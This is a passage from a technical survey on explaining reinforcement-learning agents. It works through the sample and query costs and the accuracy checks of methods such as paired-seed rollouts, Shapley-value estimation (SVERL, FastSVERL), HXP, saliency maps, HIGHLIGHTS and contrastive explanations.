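*DC-Ada* (2026), which tests small changes to how robots process their sensor data, proves that sharing random numbers between two rollouts reduces the variance whenever their covariance is positive, as it typically is when the rollouts remain similar. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds the same benefit in an economic simulation without additional runs, but tests only one simulator and one type of intervention.

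Sharing randomness between two simulated choices can also increase the variance of the estimated difference between them. Suppose a boat can pass a rock on either side, and a gust from a random direction makes exactly one side safe. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a shared gust always makes the difference 1 or −1, so its variance is 1. Independent gusts would give a variance of 0.5. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies the training of language-model agents, also gives a counterexample to the claim that sharing always helps.

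The benefit can also disappear after the two actions lead to different states. The fifth random number might then determine a slip in one rollout and an opponent's reply in the other. *Luck Is Not Skill* cites a remedy that ties each random number to a particular event rather than to its position in the sequence. This remedy needs more control over the simulator than an ordinary reset provides.

Sharing randomness between rollouts doesn't bias the average difference, because each rollout, taken alone, still follows the correct probabilities. Estimating this average therefore doesn't require the extra assumption about randomness that a counterfactual about one particular episode does.

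### Rare events

An error of 0.05 is too large to estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in a thousand episodes. A sample of 738 rollouts has a 48% chance of containing no such failure.

The probability that N rollouts all miss an event of probability 0.001 is 0.999ᴺ, which falls below 5% at N = 2,995. So about 3,000 rollouts give a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. For any small probability p, the number of rollouts needed is about 3/p. The hidden clique in the earlier example has a probability of 1 in 1.7 trillion, so seeing it with the same 95% chance would take about 5 trillion rollouts.

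Seeing a failure once proves that it is possible and gives the analyst an example to study, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens. By Chebyshev's inequality, estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10% of its value takes about 2 million rollouts. If 3,000 rollouts produce no failures, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the probability is at most about 0.001.

Resets can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a rare event, if the user already suspects where it happens. Suppose that the agent reaches a narrow bridge in 1% of episodes and falls off in 10% of those. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall takes about 3,000 rollouts from the usual starting point, but only 29 if each rollout starts on the bridge.

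### Sampling Shapley values

A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution when someone reveals the features in random order, so an analyst can estimate it by sampling orders. For each of M random orders, let C be the set of features that come before feature i. The permutation estimator is the average of M such contributions:

φᵢ ≈ (1/M) Σ [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

For behaviour, each v is itself an average over states. Beechey and colleagues avoid calculating this average by drawing one state s′ that agrees with the explained state on C and i, and another state s″ that agrees with it on C. The sample is π(s′, a) − π(s″, a), which takes two policy queries and has the correct expected value.

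Each sample is between −1 and 1, so the range is 2 and the formula gives 4 × 737.8, or 2,952 samples. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applied Hoeffding's inequality to Shapley values in this way. The range must include both the variation between orders and the noise within each order, and the limits of −1 and 1 cover both. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) makes the distinction between these two sources explicit.

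Estimating one feature's contribution takes the same number of samples whether there are 8 features or 36, but a complete explanation needs an estimate for every feature. For the 36 features of Mastermind-463, separate estimates take 36 × 5,904 = 212,544 policy queries. An analyst can halve this by revealing the features one at a time in each random order and recording every contribution, since neighbouring contributions share a query. Exact computation would require evaluating 69 billion subsets of features.

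The 95% confidence applies to each feature separately. To guarantee all features at once, *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) adds up the individual risks of error, which replaces 2/δ with 2n/δ. With 36 features, this raises the number of orders needed from 2,952 to 5,818.

A more serious problem is that an error of 0.05 may be too large. The contributions to an action's probability add up to at most 1, so if 36 features all contribute positively, their average contribution is at most 0.028. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes about 956,000 samples per feature. The number of samples needed per feature is independent of the number of features, n, only for a fixed absolute error. If the values shrink in proportion to 1/n, the number of samples per feature must grow in proportion to n² to keep the same relative error. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation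 Problems* (2017) gives the formula for relative error, in which the analyst multiplies ε by the Shapley value or by a known lower limit on it.

### Two rollouts for each outcome sample

Outcome explanations replace the two queries with two rollouts. In the version that Beechey and colleagues outlined in 2023, both rollouts start from the explained state. Whenever the agent is in that state during the first rollout, the method draws a new state that matches it on C and i, and the agent takes the policy's action for the new state. The second rollout works the same way but matches only on C. The difference between the two returns is one sample.

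If returns are between 0 and 1, each feature again needs 2,952 samples, or 5,904 rollouts. Returns in Mastermind-463 have a wider range, from −6 to 5 at the start, because the agent loses a point per guess and gains 6 for finding the code. An error of 5% of that range is 0.55 points. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 357,000 samples per feature.

The shortcut for exact outcome values can also save rollouts. The simplest case is when the agent can't revisit the explained state within an episode, as in Mastermind, where each guess fills a row of the board. The analyst then only has to estimate the expected return after each possible action once, and can use the same estimates for all subsets and features.

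### States that share the known features

All these counts assume that the analyst can sample states that match the explained state on any chosen subset of features, in proportion to how often the policy visits them. In the gridworld, the analyst only has to look up which states have y = 1. In a larger environment, the analyst usually has to search a buffer of recorded states, which may not contain enough matches.

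If one visited state in 10,000 agrees with the explained state on the features in C, a buffer of 10,000 independently drawn states has a 37% chance of containing no match. A 95% chance of at least one match requires about 30,000 states. If the buffer contains ten matches, drawing from them thousands of times adds no information beyond those ten states. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an average over ten independent states is within 0.43 of the true value with 95% probability. The figure of "two policy queries per sample" can therefore leave out a large number of environment steps needed to collect matching states.

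The search can also fail without obvious signs. Suppose the features are precise sensor readings and no two recorded states share a value for any feature. If the explained state is in the buffer, it is the only match for every non-empty subset. Revealing any single feature then appears to identify the state, so the feature that comes first in each order gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so all n features get the same Shapley value, whatever the policy does. The contributions add up correctly and the explanation looks reasonable, but it contains no information about which features matter.

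Beechey and colleagues say that learning these distributions for every subset is "not trivial". They suggest training a model to generate matching states and expect it won't need to be exact, because good policies usually visit a small part of a large environment. But training the model adds to the set-up work, and the model's errors carry over into the explanation.

### Conditional and marginal sampling

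Conditional sampling draws only states that match the known features. Marginal sampling instead keeps the known values and fills in the hidden ones from any recorded state, as if the features were independent. Every state in the buffer is usable, so there is no need to search for matches. Each behaviour sample still takes two queries, and the same recorded state can supply the hidden values for both.

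When the features really are independent, the two methods agree. Otherwise, marginal sampling can create impossible states. If the analyst keeps x = 1 from state 1 of the gridworld and takes y from a random visit, 4/7 of the results are squares that don't exist. The Shapley values for going East then depend on what the network happens to do there:

| Method | Shapley value of x | Shapley value of y |
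|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 16/21 | 2/21 |
| Marginal, if the network goes East on the missing squares | 6/7 | 0 |
| Marginal, if the network goes North on the missing squares | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The two marginal rows describe networks that behave identically in every episode. Training does not favor any action on squares the network never encounters, so a difference between the explanations would not reflect how the agent behaves in practice.

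One argument for marginal sampling is that it always gives zero to an input that the network ignores, whereas conditional sampling can give such an input a nonzero value. Beechey and colleagues reply that most networks use all their inputs to some degree, so exact zeros are rare, but they leave the choice of method to the user. Marginal sampling seems better for testing whether a network responds to an input at all, provided that the altered states are plausible. Conditional sampling is safer for explaining an agent's behaviour in the states it visits, if there is enough data.

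Earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning mostly used the Python package SHAP. According to Beechey and colleagues, SHAP implements only the version that assumes features are independent, so those applications implicitly made this assumption.

### FastSVERL: training models to replace the samples

A sampled estimate applies to one state and one policy, so the analyst has to start again for each new explanation. Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, instead trains neural networks that can explain any state the policy visits. It explains behaviour in three steps.

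The first step is to train a characteristic model, which estimates v(C) for every state, action and subset. Each training example is a visited state with some features replaced by a value that never occurs in the environment. The model learns to predict the policy's original action probability from the remaining features. It can't do this perfectly, because different states can look the same once some features are hidden. In the gridworld, if only y = 1 is visible, the correct probability of East is 1 for a third of the examples and 0 for the rest. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 1/3, which equals v(C).

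This removes the need to search for matching states, because hiding features in visited states automatically produces the right mixture. The network can also interpolate between similar states, but when matches are scarce, its estimates depend on how well it does so.

The second step is to train a Shapley model, which takes a state and an action and outputs one number per feature. Its loss is the average of

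[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ ]²

where the sum runs over the features in C. The model therefore learns contributions that add up to the effect of revealing C. Training draws a subset of size k with a probability proportional to 1/(k(n − k)), shared equally among all subsets of that size. With 36 features, sizes 1 and 35 are each about nine times as likely as size 18. The empty and full sets are left out.

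The third step is a correction. The contributions of all n features should add up to π(s, a) − v(∅), but nothing in the loss enforces this. FastSVERL calculates the shortfall and adds an equal share of it to every feature:

φᵢ = φ̂ᵢ + (1/n) [ π(s, a) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ⱼ ]

For example, in state 1 of the gridworld, which has two features, training uses only the subsets {x} and {y}. The loss is smallest when φ̂ for x is 1 − 1/7 = 18/21 and φ̂ for y is 1/3 − 1/7 = 4/21. These add up to 22/21, but the total should be 18/21. Subtracting half of the excess from each gives the exact Shapley values, 16/21 and 2/21. Splitting the excess equally is correct because the loss is symmetric in the features.

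The correction guarantees that the contributions have the correct sum, even if the Shapley model is badly trained, so checking the sum doesn't test whether the individual contributions are accurate.

The procedure is the same for predictions, with the agent's value estimate in place of the action probability. For outcomes, Beechey and Şimşek combine the altered policies for every state and subset into one conditioned policy. This policy takes the explained state and the subset as extra inputs, and its action probabilities in the explained state come from the characteristic model.

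A single value network then learns the expected return of the conditioned policy for all states and subsets. It can learn on-policy from new steps, each taken with a randomly chosen explained state and subset. The altered behaviour affects a step only if the agent is in the chosen state, which may be rare in a large environment. Alternatively, the network can learn action values off-policy from existing data, with no new interaction, but only if the data covers what the altered policy would do.

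Beechey and Şimşek prove that the models for behaviour and prediction give exact values if the networks are flexible enough, training finds the best possible solution, and the training states follow the policy's visit distribution. They have no such proof for the outcome value network. Even the behaviour proof is weaker in one respect than the sampling guarantee, because it doesn't establish how large the error is after a given number of training examples.

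### Learning from single samples

For behaviour and prediction, FastSVERL has a variant that doesn't need the characteristic model. Wherever the Shapley model's loss uses v(C), the variant draws one state s′ that matches the explained state on C and uses π(s′, a) instead. This substitute is very noisy. When only y is visible in the gridworld, the correct value is 1/3, but the target is 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise.

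The noise doesn't change the best solution. Let Y be the noisy target and g be the model's current output for it, which is v(∅) plus the contributions of the features in C. For any random Y,

E[(Y − g)²] = (E[Y] − g)² + Var(Y)

The average of Y is v(C), so the first term on the right is the original loss. The second term is the variance of the target, which doesn't depend on the model, so training can't affect it. In the gridworld example, the loss is (1/3 − g)² + 2/9, which is smallest at g = 1/3, as it would be without noise. In their proof, Beechey and Şimşek treat the noisy and original losses as equal, which leaves out the variance term, but their conclusion is still correct.

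This depends on using squared error. With absolute error |Y − g|, the best output would be the median of the targets, which is 0 in this example.

The noise makes individual training updates less reliable, and the loss no longer approaches zero as the model improves. The variant also needs matching states again. Beechey and Şimşek draw them from a buffer, so the model learns the average over the matches in the buffer, not the true v(C). If the only match in the buffer is the explained state itself, the model learns the same uninformative equal contributions as before. A characteristic model takes additional training but can interpolate in such cases.

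For outcomes, single samples can replace only the behaviour part of the calculation. Whenever the agent is in the explained state, it acts as the policy would in a randomly drawn matching state. This works with on-policy training, but the off-policy version still needs the characteristic model because it averages the learned action values using that model's probabilities.

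## Small experiments checked against exact answers

Researchers can measure an approximation's error only if they have the exact answer. This limits the tests of HXP, which scores the importance of actions, to short horizons. It limits the tests of FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate Shapley values, to environments with few states and features. Each method's developers ran these tests themselves.

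### HXP with a five-step horizon

Saulières and colleagues tested HXP in Frozen Lake, Connect4 and Drone Coverage. For each predicate, such as "the agent is in a hole", they used 1,000 five-step histories that ended with the predicate true. In Drone Coverage, four drones fly over a windy grid, and each tries to keep the 3 by 3 square around it clear of trees and other drones. The drone predicates have a local version about one drone and a global version about all four.

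The importance scores were calculated exhaustively, then again with the approximation that assumes the most likely result for each of the last n transitions. With n = 4, only the first transition branches. The table gives average times per history, and the last two columns are also averaged over n = 1 to 4.

| Environment | Exhaustive (seconds) | n = 4 (seconds) | Similarity, n = 4 | Similarity, all n | Same top action, all n |
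|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.954 | 0.975 | 86.91% |
| Drone Coverage, local | 28.19 | 0.81 | 0.961 | 0.977 | 86.57% |
| Drone Coverage, global | 27.69 | 0.80 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 88.93% |
| Connect4 | 21.51 | 0.33 | 0.918 | 0.962 | 76.19% |

In Connect4, the approximation with n = 4 reduces the number of scenarios from up to 16,807 to 7 but is only 65 times faster, probably because querying neural networks takes most of the time. With all columns open, exhaustive search queries the agent's policy at 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions for each utility. With n = 4, each of the seven scenarios needs four queries to the agent and four to the opponent, or 56 in total. This 50-fold reduction in queries is close to the measured speedup.

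The approximation needs the opponent's most likely reply, but nobody knows what that is for an average Connect4 player, so Saulières and colleagues queried a second trained network for it. These queries also explain why the approximation with n = 1 took 7.5 seconds in one example, while exhaustive search took 6.74. For the last reply, exhaustive search tries all seven columns and checks the resulting boards, which takes no queries, while the approximation needs another 2,401 queries to choose one column in each position. The approximation has fewer final boards to check, however, and over all the Connect4 histories it was slightly faster on average, at 20.49 seconds against 21.51.

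### Similarity and the most important action

The similarity measure compares the two lists of five scores, u and w:

similarity = 1 − ‖u − w‖ / (2√5)

The denominator is the largest possible distance between the lists, which occurs when every score is 1 in one list and −1 in the other. Real lists are usually much closer than that, so the similarity is high even for poor approximations. A similarity of 0.918 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 2 × (1 − 0.918) = 0.164 per score.

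In one lost Connect4 game, the exact scores for five actions were −0.053, −0.082, −0.046, 0.234 and 0.256. The approximate scores with n = 4 were −0.167, −0.067, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.393. The similarity between the two lists is 0.92, but the most important action is the fourth in the approximation and the fifth in the exact scores. A list of five zeros would also have a similarity of 0.92 to the exact scores.

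Agreement on the most important action is a better test, because HXP shows that action to the user. In Connect4, the approximation picked the same action as the exact calculation in 76.19% of histories on average, while random choice would agree in 20%. Agreement at n = 4 is probably below this average, since the similarity falls as n grows. Some disagreements matter little. In the lost game, for example, the exact scores of the top two actions differ by only 0.022.

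These results may not carry over to longer histories, which are the main reason to approximate. In Connect4, each additional deterministic transition lowered the similarity by more than the one before (0.016, then 0.024, then 0.037). For a 12-step history, the approximation would need many more deterministic transitions to finish in a reasonable time, and exhaustive search would take too long to run for comparison.

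The drone scores are exact only for a simplified environment. To make exhaustive search possible, Saulières and colleagues varied the wind only for the drone they were explaining and assumed that it always pushed the other three to the right. The wind blows right 40% of the time, so if each drone gets its own gust, all three blow right in only 6.4% of steps. Varying the wind for all four drones would give up to 4⁴ = 256 combinations per step and about 10¹² scenarios over five steps, instead of 1,024. The tests therefore measure how closely the approximation matches exhaustive search in the simplified environment, but not how much the simplification changed the scores.

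### B-HXP on 12-action histories

B-HXP explains longer histories by working backwards in short segments and choosing a new predicate after each one. Saulières and colleagues report one 12-action example for each environment. On a laptop, the explanations took 2 seconds in Frozen Lake, 10 in Connect4 and 13 in Drone Coverage. B-HXP chose the new predicates by testing sets of features on at most 10 sampled states.

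The Connect4 time is impressive because exhaustive forward search could need up to 7¹² (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰) scenarios for each utility in a history of this length. However, three timings are too few to show how the time varies between histories. Saulières and colleagues also did not compare the chosen actions with exact forward scores. They could have done so in Frozen Lake, where exact 12-step scores take little computation.

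The scores also become very small after the first few segments. In Connect4, the first move that B-HXP selected had an importance of 0.726 for winning, and the second had 0.113 for its new predicate. The last two had only 0.003, and the other moves in their segments had zero. If all seven replies are equally likely, one successful scenario out of 343 gives a score of about 0.003.

Saulières and colleagues attribute the small scores to predicates that are too specific. In Connect4, the second new predicate determined the exact board, which hardly any scenario would reach. In Frozen Lake, the highest-scoring action in the third segment had a score of zero. B-HXP selected it anyway and then stopped because the state's utility was zero, so it never scored the first five actions of the episode.

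The selected actions make some sense. Three of the four Connect4 moves helped build the winning diagonal, and the drone's selected actions moved it away from trees and other drones. But these are the developers' own interpretations of single episodes, so they are weak evidence that B-HXP finds the right actions in general.

### Exact Shapley values in Minesweeper

Beechey and colleagues applied SVERL to two successive boards from a game of 4 by 4 Minesweeper. The policy came from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. They calculated the Shapley values for behaviour and prediction from the full formula, but used rollouts to estimate the expected returns for outcomes.

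Those rollouts were probably avoidable. Every move opens a square, so the agent never returns to an earlier board, and the shortcut for outcome values requires only the expected return after each action. One backward pass through the game's roughly 175,000 boards would compute those returns exactly.

The values match the logic of the game. Several clues help locate the first mine, but only one square's clue determines the position of the second. That square had the highest value for both behaviour and outcome on both boards. For prediction, opened squares had positive values and unopened squares had negative values, which makes sense because the agent is more likely to hit a mine when it knows less.

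Exact values can still be misread. On the second board, the unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values. One possible reason is that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Beechey and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square, and the results supported it. They point out that the outcome values alone did not guarantee that the explanation was correct.

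They also correct a mistake in their 2023 paper, which swapped the contributions of the x- and y-coordinates in Taxi, a standard test environment. They now say their interpretation of the swapped values was "not entirely incorrect" but misrepresented the full contributions. People can evidently find a plausible interpretation of wrong values, so an explanation that looks sensible is weak evidence that its values are right.

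### FastSVERL in Mastermind-222

Mastermind-222 has 8 features and 53 states, so Beechey and Şimşek could calculate every kind of explanation exactly. They trained each FastSVERL model 20 times and measured its mean squared error, averaged over all states and features. The error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic model, the outcome characteristic model and the outcome Shapley model.

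A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1. Returns in this game range from −2 to 1, and the Shapley values divide differences in return among eight features. An error of 0.1 would be small for a dominant feature but could exceed the contribution of a minor one. Since 0.01 is an upper limit, the actual errors may be much smaller.

A low error can also be uninformative. In another experiment, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation models alongside the agent, and the error was low from the start because the correct Shapley values and the untrained models' outputs were both close to zero. The Shapley values were close to zero because the agent's initial random policy doesn't depend on the features. As with HXP's similarity score, it would help to know how often the models correctly identify the most important feature.

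#### Errors passed between models

Beechey and Şimşek trained the later models in two ways, using either exact characteristic values or an earlier model's approximations. The models trained on approximations were less accurate. Outcome explanations are the most vulnerable to these errors, because errors in the behaviour model carry over into the outcome characteristic model and then into the Shapley model.

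The outcome characteristic model learned in fewer updates from off-policy data than from on-policy data. The off-policy version also took no new environment steps, because it reused the steps from the agent's training. But the environment has only 53 states, and an agent that explores during training can easily cover most of them, so this test doesn't show how well the off-policy version works when the stored steps cover less of what the altered policy would do.

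#### Training without a characteristic model

The single-sample variant replaces the characteristic model with one randomly drawn matching state per training example. For behaviour, this halved the total training, and the variant finished before the standard version started training its Shapley model. It was also as accurate as a Shapley model trained on exact characteristic values, because no errors carried over from an earlier model.

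Beechey and Şimşek found similar benefits in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states. When explaining outcomes, the variant still reduced the errors passed between models, but it needed almost as many training updates. This is because it removes only the behaviour model, and most of the updates go into learning the expected returns of the altered policies.

#### Explaining a policy while it changes

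When the agent and the explanation models train together, the explanations can lag behind the policy. Beechey and Şimşek tested 1, 2, 10 and 50 explanation updates for every agent update. With 1 or 2, the error of prediction explanations in Mastermind-222 spiked when the agent's returns rose sharply, but with 10 or 50 it stayed relatively low throughout.

Keeping explanations current in this experiment therefore took around ten times as many updates as training the agent. The ratio needed probably depends on how abruptly the policy changes. The ratio made little difference for behaviour explanations in a seven-state gridworld.

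#### What the repeated runs measure

All 20 runs in the main accuracy tests explained the same trained agent. Their very small standard errors show that the results barely depend on the random starting weights and batches, but not how much the accuracy would vary between agents. Beechey and Şimşek have published code that reproduces their results exactly, but testing whether the accuracy holds more widely would require new agents and environments.

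They also describe the experiments as illustrations, not as a benchmark against other methods, and did not tune most of the training settings. They did tune the number that stands in for a hidden feature. In theory, any value that never occurs in the environment works, but large ones made training unstable. They report training updates, not running times, so the results can't be compared directly with HXP's, which are given in seconds.

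### Growth in training updates

Beechey and Şimşek tested how the training required grows with the size of the environment. They used Hypercube, a gridworld with n dimensions and l positions along each, which gives n features and lⁿ states, and counted the updates needed to reduce the loss to 0.01. This count grew roughly as a power of the number of states when the number of features was fixed, but adding features made little difference when the number of states was fixed.

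The pattern seems different in the larger Mastermind games, where the number of updates hardly changes even though the number of states grows by a factor of about 6,500 from the smallest of them to the largest. The table gives averages over 10 runs, in millions of updates.

| Game | Features | States | Behaviour characteristic | Behaviour Shapley | Outcome Shapley | Final loss, outcome Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
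| Mastermind-443 | 24 | at least 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.158 |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | at least 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.633 |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.757 |

The two experiments use different stopping rules. Training in Hypercube continued until the loss reached a fixed value, while training in these Mastermind games continued only until the loss stopped improving, which can happen at any level of accuracy.

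The three games may also be more alike than their state counts suggest. All three have the same 81 possible codes, and the larger ones only allow more guesses. If the agent usually finds the code in four guesses, the extra rows of the board stay empty and the models receive much the same states in every game. In an example from Mastermind-463, the agent made its fifth guess after earlier clues had narrowed the code down, and it never needed the sixth row. Beechey and Şimşek point out that the model correctly gave the unused rows a neutral influence, but this is an easy test because those rows almost never change.

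### Why convergence does not show accuracy

Even a perfect characteristic model has a loss above zero, because hiding features leaves the action uncertain. For a deterministic policy, a model that gave all 81 codes equal probability would have a loss of about 0.012. The trained behaviour models finished at about 0.0037, so they had learned something. But that loss includes both the unavoidable uncertainty and the models' own error, and the training curve doesn't show how much comes from each.

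The Shapley model's loss has two problems. It measures how well the model fits the characteristic model's output, so it doesn't detect errors in that output. Its minimum is also above zero whenever features interact. In the earlier example of a parliament where any two of three parties can pass a vote, the best fit gives each party 0.4, which the correction step reduces to the exact Shapley value of 1/3. The loss at this best fit is still ½(0 − 0.4)² + ½(1 − 0.8)² = 0.1.

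This makes the outcome losses in the table hard to interpret. They grow almost fivefold from the smallest game to the largest. Part of the increase comes from the range of returns, which widens from 7 points to 11 and would by itself multiply a squared error by about 2.5. The rest could come from less accurate models or from stronger interactions between features. The outcome characteristic model's loss doesn't settle at a fixed value, so it can't be used to check convergence either. Beechey and Şimşek trained that model for as many updates as the agent.

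The paper says that it can't validate accuracy against exact values in these games, and computing the full formula is infeasible with 36 features. But it could have compared a few behaviour explanations with sampled estimates, even in the largest game, Mastermind-463. A policy that never randomises visits at most 486 states there, so an analyst could store its action probabilities in a small table. An error of about 0.003 needs 956,000 samples per feature, and each sample would then require only table lookups instead of new policy queries.

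## Large experiments that query or re-run a fixed policy

An Atari agent can encounter too many screens to list, so nobody can compute an exact explanation to check an estimate against. Researchers usually test explanations of such agents indirectly, either by planting a feature that the explanation should include or by asking people to predict what the agent will do next. The methods below leave the policy unchanged. Some only query it on changed inputs, and others re-run it from chosen points.

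### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the blur-based version of perturbation saliency. The score for a region is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the frame with that region blurred, and π gives the network's raw action scores before it converts them into probabilities. A blur makes the position of a ball uncertain without adding an artificial edge, as a grey square would.

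The agents take a greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels as input. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 queries, each on a blurred copy of the frame, so Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction. That takes 16 × 16 = 256 queries per frame, plus one for the original. A 2,000-frame episode therefore takes 512,000 extra queries and no extra environment steps. The same queries also produce a map for the agent's value estimate, because one network outputs both the policy and the value estimate.

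These agents have a memory, so the network must receive each blurred frame along with the agent's memory from just before that frame. An analyst who can save and reload the memory needs one query per patch. Otherwise, the network would have to process the episode from the beginning for every patch, which would take about 512 million queries for the 2,000 frames.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the maps by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The pixels encoded the action a strong agent would take. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same place. They couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

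This is good evidence that the maps can reveal an input the agent relies on heavily, but weaker evidence for subtler readings, such as the paper's suggestion that its Pong agent paid little attention to the ball because it had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. In a survey of 31 students, the share who judged the agent without useful hints as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. But every student watched the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing.

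### Checking a saliency map by editing the game

Researchers rarely test their interpretations of saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that the papers gave further experimental evidence for only three. They then tested three claims of their own with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets a researcher set any part of a game's state.

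One claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels, the maps should also highlight a tunnel in another place. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so its salience depended partly on its location. They trained different agents from those of Greydanus and colleagues, so this result doesn't refute any particular map in the earlier paper.

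In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers, and ran the agent for 1,000 steps with 50 samples. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency varied over time in almost the same way under each. The saliency maps correctly showed that the agent used the score, but not how much its success depended on it.

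Producing a map requires only querying the policy on recorded frames. Checking this map required an editable simulator and up to 5 × 50 × 1,000 = 250,000 environment steps, including those in the unaltered game. Producing perturbation maps for all those steps, at 257 policy queries per map, would require about 64 million more queries.

Some checks need less access. Atrey and colleagues point out that an analyst could shift the Breakout bricks by editing the image, without changing the game itself. An analyst could probably also test the score's effect by painting over the digits before the image reaches the policy, although this still requires running new episodes.

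Recorded data can be enough to cast doubt on a claim. Atrey and colleagues suspected that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, but in 1,000 recorded frames the correlation between saliency and distance was weak at most. They concluded that there was no correlation, which slightly overstates the result, because one of the five enemies had a statistically significant correlation of −0.28 in the predicted direction. Moving that enemy by hand gave a similar slope to the recorded data (−0.011 against −0.008) but with far more uncertainty, so the experiment couldn't rule out a small effect.

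### Choosing which moments to show

A saliency map covers one decision at a time, and a person would need hours to look through thousands of them. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects a few moments from many episodes instead. It runs the agent in a simulator and scores each state by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its return after action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all actions. It keeps the highest-scoring states found so far and shows each as a short clip, with some of the steps before and after it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also leaves out states that resemble ones already in the summary.

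This scoring takes almost no extra computation for an agent that stores action values, because the agent already calculates them to choose each action. Scoring a 2,000-step episode takes 2,000 environment steps and 2,000 queries, with no resets. A log that includes the action values would also suffice. Without stored values, the same episode would require a resettable simulator and about 2.2 million rollouts, assuming six actions and 185 rollouts per action at each step.

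The score can also miss what makes a policy interesting. In the five-state gridworld, state 1 has the smallest gap, so a summary of the top three states would omit the move East, the only exception to the rule. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) had this problem when using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to choose states for a user study. Its agent has to shoot a dragon, and shooting was the right action in most of the selected states, so Gajcin and Dusparic changed the algorithm to include states with more varied action values.

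The score also depends on how accurate the agent's value estimates are. If they don't reflect a danger, the safe and dangerous actions will have similar values, and HIGHLIGHTS will skip the state. This matters most to someone looking for faults, since the minimum value in the score belongs to the action that a trained agent has probably tried least often.

### Following a user's suggestion

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for explaining why an agent didn't choose an alternative the user has in mind. The method turns the alternative into a second policy, simulates both policies, and lists the consequences that differ. In one example, an agent crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and the user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a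 wall and then up.

It builds the second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the values the agent learned, and Q_I favours the actions the user suggested. The bonus shrinks with distance d from the state in question as exp(−(d/σ)²), so at a distance of 3σ it has fallen to about 0.0001 of its full size and the agent behaves normally again. Unlike forcing the suggested actions, this lets the agent deviate from them to avoid a disaster.

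The method needs the agent's action values, the reward function, a transition model, and classifiers that translate states into terms a person would use, such as "next to the forest". If no transition model exists, van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning one, which adds set-up work and a new source of error. Simulating the policies in the model avoids resetting the real environment.

The bonus formula uses the difference in immediate reward between the suggested action and the agent's own. In state 1 of the gridworld, North and East both give −1, so the bonus for suggesting North is zero and the second policy still goes East. To change the action, the bonus would have to exceed the difference in action values, which is 1.

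The other problem is that the simulation can miss risks. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most likely transition at each step, which gives a single path and takes only n model steps per policy. If the agent has a 10% chance of falling into a trap at each step, the most likely ten-step path contains no fall, although the agent would fall 65% of the time. They mention building a full Markov chain as an alternative. Repeated random rollouts would also reveal the risk, at the sample sizes derived earlier.

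The evidence for the method is a survey in which 82 people compared example explanations for the small grid. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to those of a single action, and more information to less. The survey didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the agent would do. Van der Waa and colleagues left tests in large state spaces to future work because simulating several policies there could require a lot of computation.

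The contrast may not be worth simulating a second policy. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study in which complete explanations were generally more effective than contrastive ones when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger.

### Taking the agent somewhere new

An agent that always starts in the same room may never enter the others, so even a good selection of its ordinary episodes won't show what it does there. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, let the agent run until a random moment, then hand control to an exploration policy for a fixed number of steps. They then return control to the agent and show people a video of what it does next.

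This requires only ordinary interaction with the environment, without resets, a transition model or value estimates. Valid actions can reach every state in the videos. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be quicker but could produce impossible situations.

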